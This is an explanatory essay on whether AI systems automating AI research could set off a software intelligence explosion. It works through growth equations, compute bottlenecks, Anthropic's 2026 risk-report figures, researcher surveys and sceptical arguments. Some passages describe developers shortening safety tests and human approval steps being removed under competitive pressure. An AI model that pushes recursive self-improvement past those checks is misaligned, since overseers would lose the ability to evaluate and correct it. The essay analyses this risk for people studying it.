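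Doubling ρ with ten ideas to choose from helps about as much as asking for a hundred times as many ideas. With Karpathy's success rate and 1,000 ideas, the chosen idea would be an improvement about one time in six if ρ were 0.3, and about one time in two if ρ were 0.6. So skill at choosing ideas is very valuable, though general-purpose models have so far shown little of it when ranking their own proposals.

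The same formula applies when a developer tests ideas on a small model and tries only the best one on a large model. Here, ρ is the correlation between the results at the two sizes. If ρ is low, running more small tests helps little, and the developer would do better to find a small test that better predicts large-scale results.

A normal distribution may understate the value of a wide search. If each extra standard deviation doubled an idea's value, the best of 1,000 ideas would typically be worth about three times as much as the best of ten. Rare ideas like the Transformer would then matter more than the averages suggest, provided the AI system can produce them.

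### How progress can feed on itself

So far, the proposer has stayed the same. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use an invented example to explain what happens when the proposer improves. One AI system writes a research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such systems.

If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce.

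A common way to write this relationship is

dA/dt = k A^(1−b) R^m

A is software efficiency, R is the current research effort and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If b were zero, the same effort would produce the same percentage growth at any level of A. The exponent m measures how much additional effort helps at any one time. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

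Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k A^(−b) R^m. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many of these systems, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^(m−b)

This rises with A only if m is greater than b, that is, if r = m/b is greater than 1. When research effort grows at a steady rate, r equals the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

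Each doubling takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the one before. The table uses invented values, with b set to 1 and the first doubling taking a month.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 23% longer | The same | 13% shorter |
| Time for ten doublings | 30 months | 10 months | 5.8 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, so even the slowest case is fast by ordinary standards. With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency in less than eight months. That is impossible, so the equation can hold only for a limited time, until r falls.

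How quickly progress speeds up or slows down depends on more than r. Eth and Davidson in effect set m, rather than b, to 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% when b is 1. Even at that slower pace, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year if the first doubling takes a month.

A one-time improvement in proposals would raise k. If k doubled, every doubling in the table would take half as long, but progress with r at 0.7 would still slow down. Progress accelerates only if each gain in software leads to enough additional research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a related distinction using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of this feedback with the growing difficulty of research. A system can pass the critical value of 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress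 can be rapid even if the system has not passed it.

The feedback does not have to wait until AI systems do all the research. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, describes a gradual process in which researchers hand over a little more work to each generation of models. In the equation, this means that R grows with A, but less than proportionally. Suppose that doubling A multiplies research effort by 2^f, where f is between 0 and 1. Progress then accelerates if

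f × r > 1

With a hypothetical r of 1.2, f would have to be above about 0.83. f should rise as people hand over more of the work to AI, so progress could start to accelerate while some human researchers are still needed.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

In a paper published by Forethought, Eth and Davidson use *software intelligence explosion* to mean a period of accelerating AI progress that comes from software alone, with no additional chips. They ask what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research and development. They first point out that training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer could use the same chips afterwards to run a very large number of copies.

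Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would rise to many millions within a few years. The first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But AI software had been doubling in efficiency about every six months, so the workforce would soon grow. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency might then double every month or two.

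Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on r. Epoch AI estimated it for several fields by comparing improvements in algorithms with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. These had improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
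| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to modern AI. They also argue that estimates like these leave out part of the progress. Counting the gains from better scaffolds and fine-tuning, as well as those from better training, might double r, and counting new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power is fixed. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, as long as people do not act to prevent it.

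Those adjustments matter more than the measurements, because without them r could be above or below 1. Even for image recognition, Epoch AI's range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI also measured research effort by the number of researchers, although the computing power available to them was growing too. As an invented example, if efficiency doubled 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubled once, r would be 1.4. But if total research effort, counting compute as well, doubled 1.5 times in that period, r would be about 0.93.

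It is also unclear how long r could stay above 1. Eth and Davidson argue that human-level AI need not be close to any limit. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, while training the largest models of early 2025 took close to 10²⁶. If the first systems that can do all AI research also need at least 10²⁶, matching the brain's efficiency would be at least a hundredfold improvement, or more than six doublings. But the estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and nobody knows whether a computer program could learn as efficiently.

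In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, slowing long before it could become infinite. They don't know when progress from automated AI research would slow in this way. The S-shaped pattern is a good reason not to take the equation's infinite growth literally, but it does not rule out several years of normal progress in one year.

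### Can more thinking replace experiments?

More efficient software lets a developer run more AI researchers, but it doesn't provide more chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. If AI systems had a hundred times as many good ideas, there might not be enough chips to test most of them.

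This problem is less serious the more easily additional thinking can replace additional experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so more labour is useless without more compute. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased and compute did not. Its starting assumption, that labour and compute matter equally, is made up.

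| Increase in research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 |

The column for σ = 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law with p at 50%, so research never becomes more than twice as fast, however much labour the developer adds. At σ = 1, the speedup has no upper limit.

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson described an extreme form of a view he had often heard from economists, that no amount of thinking could make AI progress more than two or three times as fast. He himself considered software progress ten times as fast a real possibility. At that speed, training efficiency could improve about 10,000 times in a year. He thought the need for experiments was the strongest objection to this, but not a decisive one.

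Davidson's main reply, which he later developed with Eth, is that AI researchers could learn more from each experiment. They could find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear and analyse the data more carefully. They could also concentrate on prompts and scaffolds, which need little compute to test. And they could extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

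More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a developer can train ten times as many models of the same quality on the same chips. But this helps only if models of that quality are still worth studying. If every useful experiment requires a model close to the current frontier, the developer may use the whole gain to make its experimental models more capable, and run no more experiments than before.

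Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other by looking at what happens when their relative prices change. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive because of the quality of the data and because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. To get better evidence, they suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

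Some algorithms may also need large training runs before they help at all. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better pre-training algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability and T is training compute. Once A is greater than T, even a brilliant new algorithm adds nothing until the developer has more compute.

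The evidence for such a limit is weaker than it looks. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs only because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size, though nobody knows how many of these exist.

### Training time and the last human tasks

A developer could use some of the gains from better algorithms to shorten its training runs. This is the usual reply to the objection that software can't double in efficiency every few weeks, since a better training recipe helps only after a training run of about three months. Davidson gives the example of a developer whose algorithms have become 10,000 times as efficient. Instead of training for three months, it could train for one month and still use the equivalent of 3,333 times as much compute as before.

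Suppose that each run takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. An unlimited series of runs would then take

(length of the first run) / (1 − q)

Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months, all the later ones would fit into 20 months at q = 0.9, or 8 months at q = 0.75. No real series could continue forever, but the example shows that long training runs do not by themselves prevent acceleration. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time from full automation of AI research to superhuman AI between one and three times as long.

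However, a developer cannot use the same gain both to shorten a training run and to train a more capable model. If r is only slightly above 1, shortening the runs might use up so much of each gain that progress would no longer accelerate. Safety tests would also have to get shorter, or they would become the slowest part of the cycle.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI systems did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% as before, research would go at most 20 times as fast. Eth and Davidson reply that people could then spend all their time on the remaining tasks, which would get about 20 times as much human effort as before. But this leads to the same limit of 20. Research might not even reach that limit, since 20 people can't necessarily make a decision 20 times as quickly as one person. The limit would rise only if AI systems took over more of the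 remaining tasks.

One of those tasks could be approving changes. Davidson called this "a very sensible bottleneck to progress" and hoped developers would keep it. It differs from a shortage of chips because a developer under pressure from rivals can remove it at any time.

AI may also speed up some kinds of improvement more than others. Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that training has two necessary parts, and that its total compute is the sum of what each part uses. If both use the same amount and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. Improving that part further then adds very little to overall efficiency until the other part improves too.

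Kernels are a likely source of such a temporary spurt, because agents can test them quickly and the chip's capacity limits how fast they can get. If a kernel already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. New architectures might bring larger gains, but each one takes longer to test. An early burst of progress from AI proposals would therefore be weak evidence that the progress will last.

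### Whether current feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues, in September 2026, estimated the strength of the whole loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, has three factors:

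(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The calculation sets r, the return to research, to 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. For the third factor, it uses the relationship between training compute and index scores, which implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain an acceleration, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, so each point would have to increase it by about 15%.

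The remaining factor is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over 16 points, each point added about 9%. Research effort would then rise by about 48% when efficiency doubles, which corresponds to an f of about 0.56.

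On these figures, the feedback is a little more than half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration would require. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has probably not yet reached that point, and they think the fourfold figure for the gain is very likely too high.

Research effort also includes compute, so it should grow more slowly than staff productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour accounted for a third of research effort and σ were 1, a fourfold gain in staff productivity would multiply total effort by only about 1.6. Each point would then add about 3%, far below the threshold.

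However, the 9% is an average over all 16 points, and the most recent points probably helped more. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first eight made no difference to productivity and the last eight quadrupled it. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last eight would have added more than 17%, which is above the threshold.

The estimate is just as sensitive to r, the return to research. Estimates of how much algorithms improve each year range from about threefold to tenfold. If the tenfold figure were right and research effort still grew threefold a year, r would be about 2.1 instead of 1. A gain of 9% per point would then be enough to sustain an acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth would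 lower r if efficiency gains did not keep pace.

Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model later estimated a twelvefold gain in productivity. By Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a gain of almost twelvefold over 16 points would be right at the threshold. Anthropic may not have reached it, since the internal model may score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the estimates were informal. But if such estimates were even roughly right, the answer could change within a few model generations.

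The result is therefore much better evidence about what to measure than about how far away the threshold is. In a METR (2026) research note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming.

The calculation also leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which a developer can spend on chips and data to make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop can sustain an acceleration when the software loop alone is too weak. They leave it out of their estimate partly because it is slower, since chips and data centres take time to build. Growth in compute could also slow down if power or capital became scarce, or if local opposition blocked new data centres.

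An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might improve faster at work that helps improve algorithms, such as coding and mathematics, while abilities that are harder to test improve at the usual pace. A developer's training costs could then fall faster every month without the same acceleration in how useful its models are to a hospital or a law firm.

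## The measured pace so far and what experts expect

If AI systems already speed up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they otherwise would. The hard part is knowing what would have happened otherwise. Let v be the pace of progress with AI help, and v₀ the pace that the same staff would manage without it, using the same compute. AI help then accelerates progress by a factor of

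v / v₀

A developer can measure v by comparing the scores of successive models, but it never observes v₀. It can estimate v₀ from an earlier year's pace, although it had less compute then and perhaps easier problems. It can also ask its staff to estimate v₀, but they may misjudge it.

"The same compute" has to include the chips that run the agents. Suppose a developer gives a quarter of its research chips to agents, and its staff then make 1.5 times as much progress with each remaining chip. Overall progress is only about 1.13 times as fast (0.75 × 1.5), because the staff could otherwise have used all the chips for experiments.

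### Anthropic's estimate for the summer of 2026

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

The company's formal threshold compares the current pace with the pace before AI began speeding up research, so steady progress does not meet it.

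thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as calling a doubling a potential early warning. What Anthropic fears most is a compounding process that brings the equivalent of a 10³ to 10¹⁰ times larger scale-up within a year. If a normal year is worth a ninefold increase in compute, the low end of that range is about three normal years in one, and the high end about ten and a half. The warning would therefore come fairly close to the low end of the danger.

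Anthropic judged the pace of progress partly by its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones, as *Over eight months of progress in two* points out. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

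*Over eight months of progress in two* asks whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Later models suggest a one-off jump. An unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than its predecessor, equal to a little over a month of normal progress. thezvi suspects that this score understates Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic may have built it for internal research rather than for the range of skills in the index. Anthropic believes that AI help did not cause the earlier jump.

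The result of such a test depends heavily on the end date. Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year, and a new model, released two months after the last one, scores 8 points higher. That pace is 48 points a year, more than three times the trend. If the next model comes four months later and adds 2 points, the pace over the whole six months is 20 points a year, or 1.4 times the trend. A forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, describes the growth in the Risk Report similarly, as faster than a straight line but short of a doubling.

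Anthropic also tested how close its models come to replacing its researchers. In its CoBench test, a model has to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score more than the others', so some of Model 2's lead over it may come from the choice of problems. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, Anthropic had concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not cross the acceleration threshold either.

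### From productive staff to faster progress

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in individual productivity in March, but the company says this does not double the pace of progress, because additional research work brings diminishing returns. hugobowne summarises this explanation, from the company's assessment of Mythos Preview, in *Autonomy Threat Models*. The same assessment placed the model below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

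Compute limits the gain too. In the earlier example where labour makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in productivity made research only about 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an eightfold gain.

The twelvefold gain that some staff estimated in the autumn would give about 2.3 by the same calculation, which is close to the roughly twofold rise in the pace of Anthropic's models over the year. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the staff estimates are informal and the one-third share is a rough guess.

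The twofold rise is still the strongest sign that the pace has changed. It does not show that AI help doubled the pace, because it compares Anthropic with its own past, and the company also had more compute than a year earlier. One good year would also not mean that the change will last. But the August conclusion covered events only up to 15 July, so it may already be out of date.

### What a steady index can hide

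Epoch AI's public index is the best long record for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI found that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. With data up to 1 September 2026, it put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The top score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. So the index has risen steadily for two years, while coding agents went from a novelty to writing most of the code at Anthropic.

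The pace of growth nearly doubled from 2024. AI systems could do little research work at the time, so they can hardly have been the main cause. A likelier cause is that developers learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. If the pace doubled again, people might credit AI help, but the main cause could again be something else.

The steady growth since then is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the index rises each year by 14 points times research effort times the uplift from AI, divided by the difficulty of gaining another point. The figures in the table are invented.

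| | Human effort and compute | AI uplift | Difficulty | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Two years later, no help from AI | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Two years later, with help from AI | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 14 |

The index looks the same in the last two rows, but in the last row, progress would have slowed to about 9 points a year without AI, so AI help makes it 1.5 times as fast. I think the last row is closer to the truth, since it would be strange if agents that do so much of the engineering made no difference. We can't determine the size of that difference from the index. thezvi finds it a stretch to suppose that harder problems have cancelled out so much AI help.

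A moderate acceleration could also be too small to see. If AI help raised the pace by 50% for six months, Anthropic's index would end up 3.4 points above its trend. Mythos Preview was further above the trend than that, apparently for other reasons.

The delay between research and release makes the index even less sensitive. A model released in September 2026 draws heavily on research from the previous winter, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work. The public index also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

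Tests of research ability should show a feedback loop sooner than a general index, because the loop depends on AI getting better at research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Anthropic's CoBench results suggest improvement, though the three scores do not rise steadily.

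Better data would help more than waiting longer. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report figures like those METR suggested to Anthropic, as well as the share of research contributions that come from AI. A developer could also withhold agents from randomly chosen teams for a few months and compare their results with those of other teams. This would be the most direct way to estimate v₀, though few research teams would volunteer.

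### Twenty-five researchers on automating their own field

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, most of them researchers at AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They defined an *intelligence explosion* for participants as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustained itself without human intervention.

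Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A risk can be urgent without being likely, so this is not a forecast. Sixteen interviews included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 people both expressed such doubts and called the risk severe and urgent. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

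Most participants expected AI to speed up programming first, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts.

The participants offered several explanations for this split. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Sceptics noted that companies need to impress investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that firm believers tend to leave universities for the labs. If people choose their workplace partly by what they already believe, agreement among colleagues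 is weak evidence for either view.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was validation, since a model can easily produce many ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad. Later experiments on research ideas mostly support their view. One PhD student added that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical.

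The participants also predicted whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a released model would also speed up competitors, and the need for revenue was the main reason given against it. Anthropic's decision about Model 2 fits the prediction of internal use, although the company has sold other models that are good at research.

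These counts are rough. Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 people they invited, and they found ten of those 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. Claude sorted some of the answers into categories. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from 2026. Participants spoke of systems that could handle software tasks of an hour or two. A year later, Chan and colleagues wrote that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

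### A joint warning from companies and universities

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and 21 coauthors say that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. The coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

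The paper's conclusions are more cautious about whether this would set off an intelligence explosion. It describes the evidence as preliminary, sometimes mixed and often indirect, but consistent with an explosion driven by software alone. According to the paper, the productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

By the paper's estimate, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, no other bottleneck appeared, and the returns to research (r) stayed between 1.2 and 1.9. That range comes from estimates for three subfields of AI. Keeping r that high may be the hardest condition to meet, because it would have to hold throughout a period of enormous change.

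Chan and colleagues also argue that, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth as many human researchers, a much larger AI workforce should speed it up. The premise is convincing, but the conclusion does not follow as easily. With σ at 0.5, as in the earlier table on labour and compute, cutting labour to a tenth would slow research to 18% of its former pace, while ten times as much labour would make it only 1.8 times as fast.

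Data could be another limit. The paper cites an estimate that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present pace. A shortage of text would matter less in mathematics, programming and parts of AI research, where models can learn from their own attempts, than in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and costly experiment.

Significantly, people who lead such work at rival companies signed a paper calling preparation for an explosion an urgent priority. But the paper is not an independent check on the growth models, because Eth and Davidson are among its authors and its judgement about the threshold relies on Cunningham and colleagues. Its authors also chose to join, so their agreement does not show how common their view is.

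### Forecasts of general AI

Many surveys ask when AI will match people at most kinds of work, which is a different question from whether progress will accelerate once AI does AI research. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence. It set a demanding standard: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

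In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that a median date implies gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though medians of separate answers may not combine exactly.

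AI could automate AI research much earlier than these dates, but an explosion soon afterwards is harder to reconcile with them. Someone who expects full automation of AI research by 2030 and a tenfold pace by 2032 should expect other occupations to follow well before 2050. The median expert must therefore doubt the early automation, the explosion, or how quickly its benefits would reach every occupation, but we can't tell which from this question. FRI itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

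The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members expect AI to automate AI research comparatively soon, pays more attention to the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, if AI could complete a one-week task, a year later it could complete a task of six to eight weeks.

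Extrapolations like this are better evidence of when AI could do research projects than of what would happen next. They assume that the trend continues and that tasks with a clear test of success resemble the rest of research. There may also be no single date to forecast. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that people may hand over responsibility so gradually that no model is obviously the last one built by humans.

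### The case against an explosion

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to think AI will start producing better and better AI by itself. He noted that computer systems have improved themselves for decades, for instance through evolutionary algorithms, without causing an intelligence explosion. He argued that real recursive self-improvement also requires a system to enhance its own training and hardware, and to test the result exhaustively in the real world.

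Real-world testing is the most persuasive of his three requirements. A benchmark can give a score within minutes, but it takes months to find out whether a model gives good advice in a hospital, however fast the model runs. A developer could skip these tests and still have rapidly rising scores, but it would know less and less about what the scores meant. The other two requirements are weaker. AI systems can already improve training, at least for small models. Better hardware would help, but software can improve on the same chips. Whether that is enough to accelerate progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

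Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes a related argument. The systems that have surpassed people by the widest margin, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in settings that contained nothing but the game. Modern AI works in much more complicated settings, which give it too little feedback to improve in the same way. This fits the experiments well, because agents have done best where every attempt received a score and worst where they had to decide what success meant. The argument applies less well to the parts of AI research that do resemble a game, such as writing faster kernels.

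The main objection in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* is diminishing returns, meaning that further gains will take more and more effort even as AI systems become more capable. The estimates of r are too uncertain to rule this out.

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the loop might become explosive but questions how fast it could get. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the *generation time*, the time to go once around the loop, must shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month, and the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on, capability never becomes infinite, but after six months it could be about two million times what it was. A fixed month of safety testing for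 each generation would therefore rule out the most extreme growth in the equations, but the developer might still be unable to keep up.
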